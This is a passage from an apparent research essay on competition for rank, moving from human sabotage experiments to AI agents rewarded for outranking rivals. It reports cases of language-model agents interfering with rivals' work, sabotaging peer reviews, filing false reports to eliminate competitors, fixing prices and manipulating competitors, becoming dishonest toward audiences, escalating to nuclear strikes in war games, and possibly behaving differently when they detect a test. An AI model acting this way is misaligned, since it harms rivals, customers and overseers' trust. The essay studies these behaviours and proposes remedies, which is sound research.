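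The result broadly supports Wohlforth's argument about rivals of nearly equal rank. The role of a stable hierarchy fits his argument less well, since stability should make ranks clearer. Perhaps an unresolved rivalry stands out more when everyone else's place is settled. A collision is also not always an attack, since both drivers may have wanted only to win the corner and each may have expected the other to yield.

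### From strangers to states

A war costs far more than these participants had to pay. In Fearon's example of a fight over $100, each side pays $1 for every dollar the other loses. Participants in Zizzo and Oswald's experiment paid at most a quarter of that, and they already destroyed less at that price than at lower ones.

In the bargaining model, θ is the weight a side gives to its rival's result. Someone who compares themselves with a single rival will pay 25p to destroy £1 of the rival's money only if θ is at least 0.25. With war costs of 0.1 each, a θ of 0.25 narrows the bargaining range from 0.2 to 0.12, which still leaves room for a settlement. That θ probably overstates the players' concern for rank, because many of them were punishing others for receiving undeserved gifts.

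Laboratory saboteurs also risked very little, because their victims could not identify them. Charness and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people destroyed less when they expected retaliation, and others in which the chance to take revenge led to vendettas. Anonymous sabotage is therefore a better model for secretly bribing a rival's shipyard than for invading a neighbour, whose government will know who attacked it.

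Governments also make decisions collectively. Only about 7 per cent of participants sabotaged anyone in a typical round without medals and hats, and a cabinet might overrule a minister inclined to do the same. But a head of government who cares unusually strongly about rank may face little opposition, and people who seek high office may not be typical of the population.

The findings on whom people target probably apply to states better than the findings on how aggressive people are, because the choice of target depends less on the size of the stakes. Saboteurs targeted the person ranked just above them, and drivers collided with their near-equals. Both patterns fit the expectation that states fight over rank with rivals of similar or slightly higher standing, although similarly ranked states often have territorial disputes as well.

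In Charness and colleagues' experiment, participants in groups drawn from a single school sabotaged one another less but spent more on raising their own scores. If states behave similarly, those with a common identity would still compete for rank, but they might spend more on their own achievements and less on damaging their rivals.

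## AI agents trained or selected to outrank one another

Students who sabotage a stranger's score for no pay presumably dislike being ranked low. A computer program can behave the same way without any such feeling if its training rewards finishing ahead. In *reinforcement learning*, a program called an agent tries actions and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it did. The training procedure then adjusts the agent so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. The agent may be a simple program that moves around a video game, or a large language model that writes text and operates software.

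Pressure to outrank rivals can come from a *relative reward*, which depends on how an agent does compared with other agents. It can also come from selection, when a developer rewards each agent only for its own results but keeps and copies those that rank highest. An agent that has finished training may also see a ranking while it works, along with an instruction to come first. None of these requires pride or a wish for esteem. The other agents don't have to agree on who ranks where or defer to the winner, so this is competition for rank without status in the full sense.

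### When hindering pays

Suppose an agent can either work, which earns it 3 points, or hinder a rival, which earns it 1 point and costs the rival 4. If its reward is its own points, it works. Now suppose its reward is its own points minus λ (lambda) times its rival's. Working still yields 3, but hindering yields

1 − λ × (−4) = 1 + 4λ.

The agent prefers to hinder when 1 + 4λ is greater than 3, so when λ is above 0.5. Here λ plays the same role as θ in the bargaining model. When λ is 1, hindering is worth 5 to the agent, even though it leaves the pair 3 points worse off, whereas working would have left them 3 points better off.

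Having more rivals weakens the incentive to hinder any one of them, as in Snidal's argument about relative gains. If the reward compares the agent with the average of five rivals, taking 4 points from one of them lowers the average by only 0.8, so hindering a rival earns the agent more reward than working only if λ is above 2.5.

Selection can have a similar effect even if no reward depends on how rivals do. Suppose a developer runs two agents and copies only the one that finishes with more points. An agent that is 4 points behind with one action left will still finish a point behind if it uses that action to work. If it hinders its rival instead, it closes the gap by 5 and wins by a point. Among agents in that position, only those that hinder get copied, so the habit can spread.

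In a 2003 model by John Morgan and Ken Steiglitz, described in *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024), a strategy spreads if it earns more than the opponents it meets. In the usual model of evolution, it spreads if it earns more than the population's average. In the example, two workers who meet get 3 each and two hinderers get −3 each, while a worker who meets a hinderer gets −1 and the hinderer gets 1. Working earns more against either type of opponent, so workers take over under the usual rule. But a hinderer finishes 2 points ahead of every worker it meets, so under Morgan and Steiglitz's rule hinderers take over and everyone ends up with −3. Their intermediate version subtracts only a fraction of the opponent's payoff, and with these numbers the outcome changes when that fraction passes 0.5, as it did with λ.

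The number of competitors also seems to matter. In simulations of one bargaining game, *Prejudice driven spite* (2025) found that when selection was strong, spite was rarer in a population of 100 than in populations of 10 or 20.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) predicts that selecting AI systems by relative performance could favour aggression, dishonesty and spite, as evolution may have done in humans. One experiment it describes suggests that the outcome depends on which model the process starts with. Vallinder and Hughes had language models play a cooperation game over several generations, in which each generation could inherit successful strategies from the last. Groups of Claude agents cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time throughout. GPT-4 agents started at about 70 per cent and declined, and Gemini agents were often below 60 per cent.

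Selection can also work through the people who build agents, so a ranking can shape agents that never see it. In a contest described in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025), teams regularly watched the leaderboard and adapted their agents to resemble those at the top. A few teams disguised their agents' names so that others could not guess how the agents worked, though this was concealment rather than sabotage.

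### Which training methods reward hindering

In *self-play*, an agent improves by playing against copies of itself. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) applies this method to conversation games between two language agents, typically with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The two rewards always sum to zero, so reward is purely relative, and anything that hurts one player helps the other equally. This is harmless in chess, where players can only move pieces and taking the opponent's queen is part of the task, but a conversation allows many more moves, including lies.

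In a *league*, an agent plays many opponents, including older versions of itself and specialists trained to find its weaknesses. DeepMind used a league to train AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II. Each match rewards an agent for doing better than its opponent, as in self-play. The league table gives an agent a further reason to hinder others only if both the table affects outcomes, such as which agents survive, and the agent can influence matches it isn't playing in.

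*Population-based training* selects agents by rank. Many agents train at once, and the software periodically replaces the weakest with altered copies of the strongest. If each agent learns alone in its own copy of a game, it can't lower another agent's score, so it can avoid replacement only by playing better. Agents that share one game may face the same choice as the agent that was 4 points behind.

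*Group relative policy optimisation*, a common way of training language models, compares answers with one another but does not reward sabotage. The model writes several answers to the same question. The training procedure scores them, subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation. A correct answer therefore counts for more when fewer of the others are correct. If three answers out of four are correct, each counts for about 0.58, and if only one is correct, it counts for 1.73. But the model writes each answer separately, and no answer can change another's raw score. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a group-relative baseline to help train agents to cooperate.

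A ranking therefore encourages agents to hinder one another only where they can affect one another's results. Agents can also harm others without competing for rank. The same study found that standard reinforcement learning made language models opportunistic in social dilemmas, in which each player can gain at the group's expense. An agent that maximizes only its own payoff will take such gains even if it gives no weight to rank.

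### An early experiment with built-in envy

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, deliberately gave learning agents a concern for how they compared with others. They used a formula for *inequity aversion* that economists had developed to explain human behaviour. In a group of N, an agent's reward is

its own points − α/(N − 1) × (the total by which others are ahead of it) − β/(N − 1) × (the total by which it is ahead of others).

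Hughes and his co-authors loosely call the α term envy and the β term guilt. They got their strongest results with α at 5 and β at 0.05. At those values, an agent in a group of five loses 1.25 reward for every apple that each rival is ahead, and gains only 1 for eating an apple itself.

In one game, five agents gathered apples that regrew only where other apples were left nearby. An agent could give up 1 point to fine another agent 50. Ordinary agents picked too many apples and ruined the orchard. A single envious agent prevented this by fining those that took too much, but the group lost a huge number of points to the fines.

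In a two-player game, the richer agent started with twice as many apples, and the poorer one could press a button to remove any apples the richer one had not yet collected. Envious agents pressed the button even though it brought them no apples, while ordinary agents did not. The envious agents behaved much like the people in Zizzo and Oswald's experiment who paid to destroy other players' money.

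In the second game, a learning agent clearly harmed a rival for no material gain. But the researchers had written envy into the reward, so the game does not show that ordinary training produces envy. The orchard game also complicates the argument against relative rewards, because in that game the same envy protected a resource that everyone needed.

### Harm to rivals

Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, compared a reward for an agent's own score with a reward for the difference between two scores. Two copies of a language model each had to prepare a software release before a deadline, sharing a limited pool of machines. Each could cancel or restart the other's jobs, though its instructions made it responsible only for its own. The competitive reward was 50 plus half the difference between the agent's score and its rival's. Kanchi described the reward in the instructions and did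 not train the models on it.

Kanchi also varied whether a list of possible actions included interfering with the rival's work, and whether the list stated what interfering would achieve. Each combination had 52 runs. No model interfered when the list left that option out, even though the tool to do so was still available. The table gives the number of runs in which a model interfered when the list included the option.

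| Reward | Effect of interfering | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score | Not stated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own score | Stated | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Score difference | Not stated | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Score difference | Stated | 18 | 52 | 48 |

The relative reward made a large difference when the list stated the effect, but otherwise the difference was statistically clear only for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned the reward formula or relative standing for 88 per cent of the acts of interference, which supports the idea that they were responding to the reward.

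However, these agents gave up almost nothing by interfering, because the agent that started behind didn't finish its own release in any run. With its own score at 0 and its rival's at 100, its competitive reward was 50 + (0 − 100)/2 = 0, and ruining the rival's release raised it to 50. In the earlier example, an agent had to give up 2 points of its own to hinder its rival. Here any weight on the rival's score would have been enough to make hindering worthwhile, so the experiment doesn't measure how much useful work a model would sacrifice for rank.

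In a smaller test where agents handled computer security incidents, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in nine runs out of ten when they knew what effect this would have. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never did, usually on the grounds that it would be harmful or unfair. Ten runs is a small sample, and Opus 5.5 may have recognised that it was being tested, but the result suggests that a relative reward does not make sabotage inevitable.

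*When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates an academic conference in which rank also decides who succeeds. Fifty language-model agents submitted papers and reviewed one another's, and the conference accepted the top 27 per cent. Reviewers could score a rival's paper lower than it deserved. Two groups of five agents had agreed to help one another's papers. Reviewers outside these groups marked rivals down in 12 per cent of their opportunities if they ran on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 13 per cent if they ran on Qwen3.7-Flash. Group members did so in 75 and 30 per cent, respectively.

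Group members sabotaged more than other agents partly because a group gains more from it. Knocking out a rival's paper frees one place, which may go to any of the papers next in line. If there are 20 of these and one is the saboteur's, the saboteur gains on average only 1/20 of an acceptance, while a group of five with one paper each gains five times as much. But when Li and colleagues told members to count only their own papers, they still sabotaged more than others, by 39 per cent to 12 per cent for DeepSeek and 26 per cent to 15 per cent for Qwen. Li and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that language models favour their own group. Their instructions always presented sabotage as an option, so the study does not show how often models would sabotage rivals without that prompt. In Kanchi's software-release experiment, no model interfered unless the list mentioned interference.

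In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026), agents competed for users' attention on social media, for customers of a chatbot service, or for fish in a shared lake. Any agent could report another for breaking the rules, and a single report removed the accused. Before the competition, Ye and Steinhardt had trained half of the agents on bad advice and insecure code, which tends to make a model misbehave more generally, and the other half on good versions of the same material.

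In the social media and chatbot contests, the badly trained agents filed many more false reports than the other agents, though nobody had trained them to do so, and some reasoned explicitly about eliminating competitors. Honest agents disappeared almost as fast as dishonest ones. In the lake, where agents benefited from removing whoever was overfishing, most of the badly trained agents' reports were accurate. Both groups of agents faced the same competition, so competition alone does not explain the false reports, but it gave agents already inclined to misbehave a reason to target their rivals.

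Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, runs a longer contest in which language models manage competing vending machines for a simulated year. A page of notes titled *Andon Labs* quotes instructions that threaten the less profitable agents with shutdown. According to Futurism, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel to fix prices and steered competitors towards expensive suppliers. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that a later model, Claude Fable 5, planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so it could dictate the competitor's prices.

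The expensive suppliers are a case of harm to rivals, but the cartels are not, because fixing prices also raises rivals' profits, at customers' expense. An agent that cared only about its rank would gain nothing by raising everyone's profits equally. It might propose a minimum price and then undercut it, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in a contest reported in Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). However, an agent that only wanted money might do that too.

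### Deception and wasted effort

In other experiments, competing models were dishonest towards an audience but did not damage their competitors. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A model wrote two versions of a message, 20 simulated people chose between them, and training made the model more likely to produce the preferred version. One variant also trained the model to predict what the audience thought of each version.

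The messages became more persuasive and, in most cases, less honest, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. After training with the audience's thoughts, the share of Qwen's social media posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. Llama's sales pitches misrepresented the product 2.6 per cent of the time, up from 2.3. But the share of Llama's social media posts that contained disinformation fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent.

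El and Zou attribute the dishonesty to competition, but their training resembles group relative policy optimisation more than a sabotage contest, because the same model wrote both messages and neither could damage the other. Customers may like exaggeration, in which case a model trained to raise their rating of a single pitch would also learn to exaggerate. Comparing the two kinds of training would show how much of the dishonesty comes from competition.

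In *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025), four leading models discussed a question either without competition or after reading that there could be only one winner and that the loser would be removed from the platform. On questions of opinion, the competing models boasted more and used more inflammatory language. Their factual accuracy score fell from 0.50 to 0.26, and they drifted off topic far more often. They also insulted one another more, which is the nearest they came to harming rivals. The lost accuracy looks more like the waste in a contest, since effort that could have gone into the answer went into winning. The instructions always combined the ranking with the threat of removal, so the threat may have had as much effect as the ranking.

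Misbehaviour doesn't always help an agent to win. In a tournament in *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten agents chose content to post on a discussion site. The three that chose harmful content least often took the top three places, and nine of the ten would have scored higher without their harmful choices. All ten could see one another's standings, so the tournament can't show how seeing them affected the agents' choices. The vending contests offer some evidence that misbehaviour does help. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but performed worse. This evidence is weak, because two models can differ in many ways besides their honesty.

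### Competition as a teacher

Developers have good reason to make agents compete, because competition makes them more capable. When an agent's opponent improves at the same rate as the agent, the task stays at about the right difficulty. Hammond and colleagues credit self-play with much of the success of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, and describe agents that learned to use tools by playing hide and seek. *SPIRAL* (2025) reports that self-play on zero-sum games also encourages language models to reason.

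This is a strong argument for keeping competition in training, but not for rewarding every way of winning. Most of the benefit comes from facing a hard opponent within a game. An agent learns nothing about Go by disabling its opponent, and a developer can rule that out without making the opponent weaker. Such limits are harder to set in negotiation and persuasion, where the winning skills may include manipulation. Hammond and colleagues mention an agent that learned to mislead others over a shared communication channel.

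### Changing the reward

The simplest remedy is an absolute target, which rewards an agent for its own points rather than its rank. With that reward, the agent in the first example goes back to work. But the developer then has to know what a good score is. If a test is unusually hard, every agent's score falls but the ranking stays informative, which is one reason developers rank agents. Agents that need the same customers or machines can also still conflict under absolute targets, since one agent's loss may be another's gain.

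A team reward goes further by rewarding each agent for the group's total. In the example, working is then worth 3 and hindering is worth 1 − 4 = −3. Hughes and colleagues warn that agents trained this way can become lazy, because they are rewarded for others' work, and may cope badly with unfamiliar partners. A team reward that does not cover everyone can also harm outsiders. In Li and colleagues' groups of five, DeepSeek members sabotaged outsiders in 75 per cent of their opportunities with a team reward and 39 per cent without one.

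The developer can also penalise harm directly. If λ is 1, hindering is worth 5 and working 3, so the expected penalty has to exceed 2. If the developer detects only one act in five, the penalty for each detected act has to exceed 10. Detection is the difficult part, and Ye and Steinhardt found that relying on agents to report offenders can give those agents another way to harm one another. Their best system tracked how reliable each agent's reports had been and punished repeated false reports more and more heavily. It wrongly removed half as many honest agents as the system that believed every report, while removing the same share of dishonest ones.

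## Whether language models take on human concern for status

Language models learn from human writing, much of it about people who envy colleagues, avenge slights or refuse to come second. A model trained on such text may treat a loss of rank as a reason to compete harder or harm a rival, even when rank brings it no reward. We can call this the inheritance hypothesis. If a model does care about rank in this way, changing its rewards will not be enough to stop it from seeking status.

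Several other things look like concern for status. A model can explain why Sazonov feared for Russia's place among the powers without acting on what it has learned about status. It can play a status-conscious character assigned by a user or scenario. It can also follow an instruction to win. None of the experiments below could show whether a model feels anything when it loses, which is a separate question.

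These distinctions affect the remedy more than the harm. A model that deletes a rival's files while playing a jealous colleague still does harm, but its developer can stop assigning it that character. A concern for status learned from millions of documents could appear even in tasks where nobody had mentioned winning.

Kanchi's software-release experiment comes close to testing whether language models take on human concern for status, because some agents had a reward that did not depend on the rival's score. Those agents seldom interfered with the rival's work, and the few that did may have been trying to get the machines they shared with the rival. The result is some evidence against a strong built-in concern for rank.

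### Giving up points to hurt a rival

Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, looked for envy in eight models available in 2025, including GPT-5-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model chose one of four options that gave points to itself and to another model. It then learned that it was ahead or behind, by a little or a lot, and could change its choice. Finally it learned what the other model had supposedly chosen and could change again. There were 896 conversations for each of three sets of options. This was the first set:

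| Option | Own points | Rival's points | Lead over rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| D | −3 | −5 | 2 |

A model that cares only about its own points should choose A. If it values its own points minus λ times its rival's, it prefers B to A when 4 − 2λ > 5 − 7λ, which means λ > 0.2. Options C and D hurt the rival more but do not lengthen the lead, so a model would choose them only if λ were above 1, meaning it cared more about the rival's losses than about its own gains.

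Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose option B every time, and Mistral Small also chose it reliably. Ramamoorthy and colleagues call Mistral cooperative and the other two ethical but rigid, though all three made the same choice. Claude justified option B partly as a "positive-sum outcome", but option A would have given both models more.

Some models did more harm. In one conversation, Qwen gave up 4 points by switching from option A to option C after its rival made a hostile move. Ramamoorthy and colleagues interpret this as Qwen putting relative position before points. But retaliation explains the switch better than concern for rank does, because option B would have produced the same lead while giving up only 1 point.

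In the second set of options, hurting the rival does increase the lead. Option B gives 4 points to the model and 1 to its rival, while C gives 2 and −2, so a model prefers C when λ is above two-thirds. Llama 4 Maverick moved to options that heavily penalised its rival, even when it lost points by doing so. This is the best evidence so far that an ordinary language model will give up points to increase a lead.

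This is still weak evidence that losing rank makes a model more hostile. The instructions presented the task as an evaluation out of 100 points, which a model could easily take as a contest to win. Ramamoorthy and colleagues also averaged their scores over all three turns, which mixes choices made before and after the news about rank. Some of the harm may have been a mistake. DeepSeek defended option D by saying that −3 points for itself and −4 for its rival would leave the rival a point ahead, when it would have left the rival a point behind.

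The same researchers gave models questionnaires designed to measure envy in people. On one, average ratings ranged from 4.73 to 6.73 out of 7. Gemini 2.0 Flash called a rival's greater intelligence "infuriating", but it had to write a reflection as well as a rating, and the statement it was rating already called this "hard to bear". Another questionnaire asked models to compare themselves with an imaginary sibling, and Gemini gave the most modest answers of the eight. When researchers asked directly, models mostly answered that they were not envious. Models can write as an envious person would, but their answers vary too much with the questions to establish a stable concern for status.

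Another experiment found less envy in a language model than people usually show. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) studied Google's Gemma in a game where one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept the split or leave both with nothing. It estimated two parameters that Hughes and colleagues had built into their agents, α for dislike of being behind and β for dislike of being ahead. People usually have a higher α than β, but Gemma had an α of 0.454 and a β of 0.542. Even that α looks too high, because Gemma accepted any positive offer. A player with that α should refuse 20 out of 100, since the gap between the two shares is 60 and 20 − 0.454 × 60 is below zero.

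Models also cooperate in some markets where a concern for rank should make them compete harder. Suppose two firms with no costs sell at a price of 12 minus their combined output. If they cooperate, each produces 3 units and earns 18. If each maximises its own profit, it produces 4 and earns 16. But if each tries only to earn more than the other, it produces 6, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that language models tended to cooperate in a game of this type over several rounds in a non-zero-sum setting. The researchers warn that the results depend on the prompt and the model.

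### Being told who ranks higher

Deference is part of status, so a model that had absorbed human habits might also defer to agents with higher titles. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) tested this with GPT-4.1-nano, a small model from 2025. Two copies each rated how positive a film review was, saw the other's rating and could revise their own. Barkett described one copy as a senior expert and team leader and the other as a junior trainee. In about 500 trials, the junior copy moved towards its partner's rating 59 per cent of the time and the senior copy 24 per cent. When both had the same title, each moved about 43 per cent of the time.

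Barkett then paired GPT-4.1-nano with an older and weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. With equal titles, each moved towards the other in about three-quarters of the trials. When GPT-4.1-nano was the senior partner, it moved towards the other in only 37 per cent of trials, but giving the senior title to GPT-3.5 Turbo changed almost nothing. Barkett concludes that differences in ability matter more than titles. However, the two models deferred equally when neither had a title, so ability alone produced no hierarchy. GPT-3.5 Turbo may have ignored the titles, since its rate of deference stayed between 74 and 78 per cent throughout.

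Barkett's titles described expertise in the task, so a trainee had good reason to listen to an expert. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which some agents read about a colleague's experience and then receive a recommendation from that colleague that conflicts with clinical guidelines. An agent that followed the recommendation would be putting rank over evidence. But accepting another's higher rank is almost the opposite of what the inheritance hypothesis predicts. A junior copy giving up points to get rid of its title would be more relevant to that hypothesis.

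In the *MemeEconomy* tournament, agents chose harmful content 63.3 per cent of the time after the platform removed one of their posts, compared with 34.5 per cent after a round without a removal. The rounds after a removal mostly show the usual behaviour of agents that often choose harmful content, because those agents are the most likely to lose posts. One of them, Gemma3-27B, chose harmful content 91.7 per cent of the time. Finding any effect of the setback would require comparing each agent's choices after a removal with its own choices after other rounds.

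Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, provides a much larger sample but less control. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 of its agents and found that they posted more after receiving many upvotes, as people who enjoy approval might. Hostile posts early in a thread made later replies more hostile, but agents rarely escalated quarrels and usually disengaged. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that votes on Moltbook carry little information and that posting and upvoting change when the agents' instructions change. Upvotes there are therefore a poor measure of esteem, so the extra posting is weak evidence that agents seek it.

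Ma and colleagues had the same leading models of 2025, such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, debate with and without competition. Without it, the models boasted a little but otherwise hardly competed. On persuasive essays, their combined score for boasting, insults, flattery and alarmist language rose from 0.27 without competition to 1.18 with it, but only to 0.71 when a judge commented on the quality of the proposals after each round. The presence of rivals was evidently not enough to make these models very competitive.

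### Language models in simulated wars

Researchers have also put language models in charge of imaginary states. In an early example, Rivera and colleagues' *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) tested five models of the GPT-4 and Claude 2 generation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises the results: all five escalated at first, peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and most models occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. It also describes similar findings from 2025 for 12 newer models, including o1 and Claude 3.5. These results show that models can escalate, but they don't explain why.

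In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) collected far more of the models' reasoning. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and no model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession.

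The rules explain much of this. The side that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A side that conceded lost ground to an opponent that did not. A model could therefore escalate in order to win, without any concern for status or resolve.

The models gave three kinds of reasons. Some were about resolve, as when Claude wrote that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve". Others were about rank, such as Claude's stated fear of "appearing to be a declining power". The rest were only about winning, as when GPT-5.2 wrote on the last turn of one game, "We are currently behind, and there is no future turn to recover".

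Payne writes that the models brought up credibility and reputation spontaneously, and counts 9.2 references to credibility per game for Claude, 6.8 for Gemini and 4.1 for GPT-5.2. But the models had to assess their opponent's credibility in the first step of every turn. The briefings also supplied much of the language about rank. In one, a leader's main concerns were "state prestige, ideology, personal legacy". In some games, the model playing the declining power was told that backing down would set off "a cascade of challenges globally", and Claude's later warning of "cascade effects globally" nearly repeated that instruction.

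Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently with the same briefings, and that their styles persisted whichever side they played. That is a good argument against the briefings having determined their behavior, but it does not show that the models would have mentioned prestige if nobody had given them a leader who cared about it.

The effect of deadlines provides a little more evidence about motive. GPT-5.2 lost all its games against other models when there was no deadline, but won 75 per cent of those with one, often by escalating sharply near the end. As in the last dispute over the island, a government that only wants to deter later challengers has nothing to gain by fighting on the final turn, so GPT-5.2's late escalation is hard to explain as an attempt to build a reputation for resolve. A concern for status could explain it, but the rules explain it better, since whoever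 held more territory at the deadline won. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not account for the whole difference in results.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, removed more of the possible motives. Nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, advised a state in the final round of a game, when a nuclear launch could not deter anyone later. Only that state had nuclear weapons, and in one scenario it was certain to win first place without using them. Yet in English five of the nine models recommended a launch in 79 to 100 per cent of 30 runs each. The models were told that the leadership expected the adviser to "WIN", and Claude Sonnet 4.6's explanation for one launch was that it "eliminates all uncertainty". Such extreme escalation, with no clear gain in rank or resolve, gives reason not to infer either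 motive from escalation alone.

### How far to trust the reasons

A model's explanation may have little to do with what produced its choice. Payne tried to reduce this problem by having the models write their assessments and forecasts before they chose an action. He points out that Claude explained why it would threaten a strategic nuclear strike but not carry one out, and that it never carried one out. But in games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 often described its worsening position accurately and still did little about it. Writing the reasons first means they could have influenced the choice, but it doesn't show that they did.

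Explanations can also make an action sound better than it is. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models in a simulated dispute over Greenland, and all eight escalated more when the scenario was framed around coercion. In one game Mistral Large 3, playing the United States, chose coercive actions while citing legal norms. A researcher who relied only on its explanations would have concluded that it was defending those norms. Sazonov's explanations present the same difficulty, since he gave different reasons to different audiences. Researchers can, however, rerun a simulated crisis. If a model says it is escalating because its allies are watching, they can remove the allies and see whether it still escalates.

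### A test that separates the motives

The same approach could test the inheritance hypothesis without a war. A convenient starting point is a game in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), in which an agent can spend 1 token to remove 3 from another agent. Suppose four agents earn tokens on separate tasks and are told that only their own tokens count. An agent with 20 tokens could then move up a place by spending 2 to bring a rival down from 22 to 16, but it would have 2 fewer tokens itself.

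Researchers would vary three things independently: whether the group sees a ranking, whether the same agents will meet again, and whether everyone learns who made each deduction. That gives eight versions. The agents should always see the token totals, so that the ranking adds no information about whom they could overtake. A second set of eight would leave out the language of status.

| Explanation | Showing the ranking | Meeting again | Making deductions public | Removing status words |
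|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for status | More deductions, mainly from the agent just above | Little change | Fewer, if the group dislikes sabotage | Little change |
| Concern for resolve | Little change | More, mainly after an attack | More, if the agents will meet again | Little change |
| Treating the ranking as an instruction to win | More | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Playing a status-conscious character | More | Depends on the character | Depends on the character | Far fewer |
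| Mistakes | No change | No change | No change | No change |

An agent that cares only about its tokens should never spend them on a deduction against a rival it will meet only once. It might do so to deter rivals it will meet again, and would then behave as the row for resolve predicts. Publicity distinguishes resolve from status fairly well, because a secret deduction cannot make an agent look resolute but can still change the ranking. The prediction about status would reverse in a group that admired aggression, as groups of states often have, so the researchers should also measure what the other agents think of those who make deductions.

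Concern for status and obedience to an implied instruction are harder to separate. One solution is to tell half of the agents that the ranking is only for record-keeping and that nobody wants them to improve their place in it. An agent that was only following the implied instruction should then stop making deductions. If it continued, and still picked the agent ranked just above it, the case for a concern with rank would be much stronger. Letting agents spend the same tokens on raising their own score would show whether a low rank makes them compete harder or do harm.

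Researchers could remove the status words by replacing "rank", "leader", "winner" and "punish" with neutral terms and giving the agents coded labels. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* does part of this by describing the same payment in four ways, including as "punishment" and as "deduction". The neutral version still needs an order that the agents can recognise, such as a list sorted by tokens, because otherwise they would have no rank to care about.

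A drop in deductions after this change would show that the model has no general concern for its position. It could still sabotage a colleague in an office where everyone talks about rank, because if it learned about status from human text, human words may be what triggers the behaviour. If deductions continued without those words, that would suggest something broader than imitating familiar stories.

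The test would need many more runs than most of these studies used. Researchers would need about 300 runs in each condition, compared with Touchent's 30, to have a good chance of detecting a rise in sabotage from 7 to 14 per cent. Medals and donkey hats produced a rise of about that size among students. Researchers would also need several models, because running one model 300 times is more like questioning one person repeatedly than questioning 300 people.

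### What could hide or imitate the tendency

After a model has learned from human text, developers train it further, and this later training may suppress a concern for status. Payne suggests that training on human ratings explains GPT-5.2's restraint in games without deadlines. He calls this a hypothesis, because outsiders cannot see how OpenAI trained the model. If he is right, a peaceful result in an ordinary test may not hold under pressure. But the argument can also make the inheritance hypothesis impossible to disprove, because its supporters could attribute every failure to find envy to later training.

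A model may behave better than usual if it treats a scenario as a possible safety test, but it may be more ruthless if it treats the scenario as a game, just as people are more ruthless in board games. Touchent presented the nuclear decision as an academic game because several models refused to answer when asked directly. The launch rates therefore measure what the models do in a game, and may be a poor guide to how they would advise a government.

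Small changes in wording can also outweigh the effect researchers are looking for. In Touchent's scenario where victory was already certain, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to write out all its analysis in English raised the English figure to 93 per cent. When the English prompt told it to reason in Japanese, the figure was 37 per cent. None of these changes altered anyone's rank, the chance of meeting again or who was watching. A researcher who tests for status concerns with a single wording could easily mistake such an effect for envy.

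Researchers could check for suppression by running the token game on the same model before and after its later training, with many wordings each time. If showing the ranking increased deductions only before that training, the model would have picked up the tendency from text, and the training would have either removed it or taught the model not to show it in a test. To tell which, they would need to repeat the comparison within ordinary tasks that give no hint of a study of rivalry.
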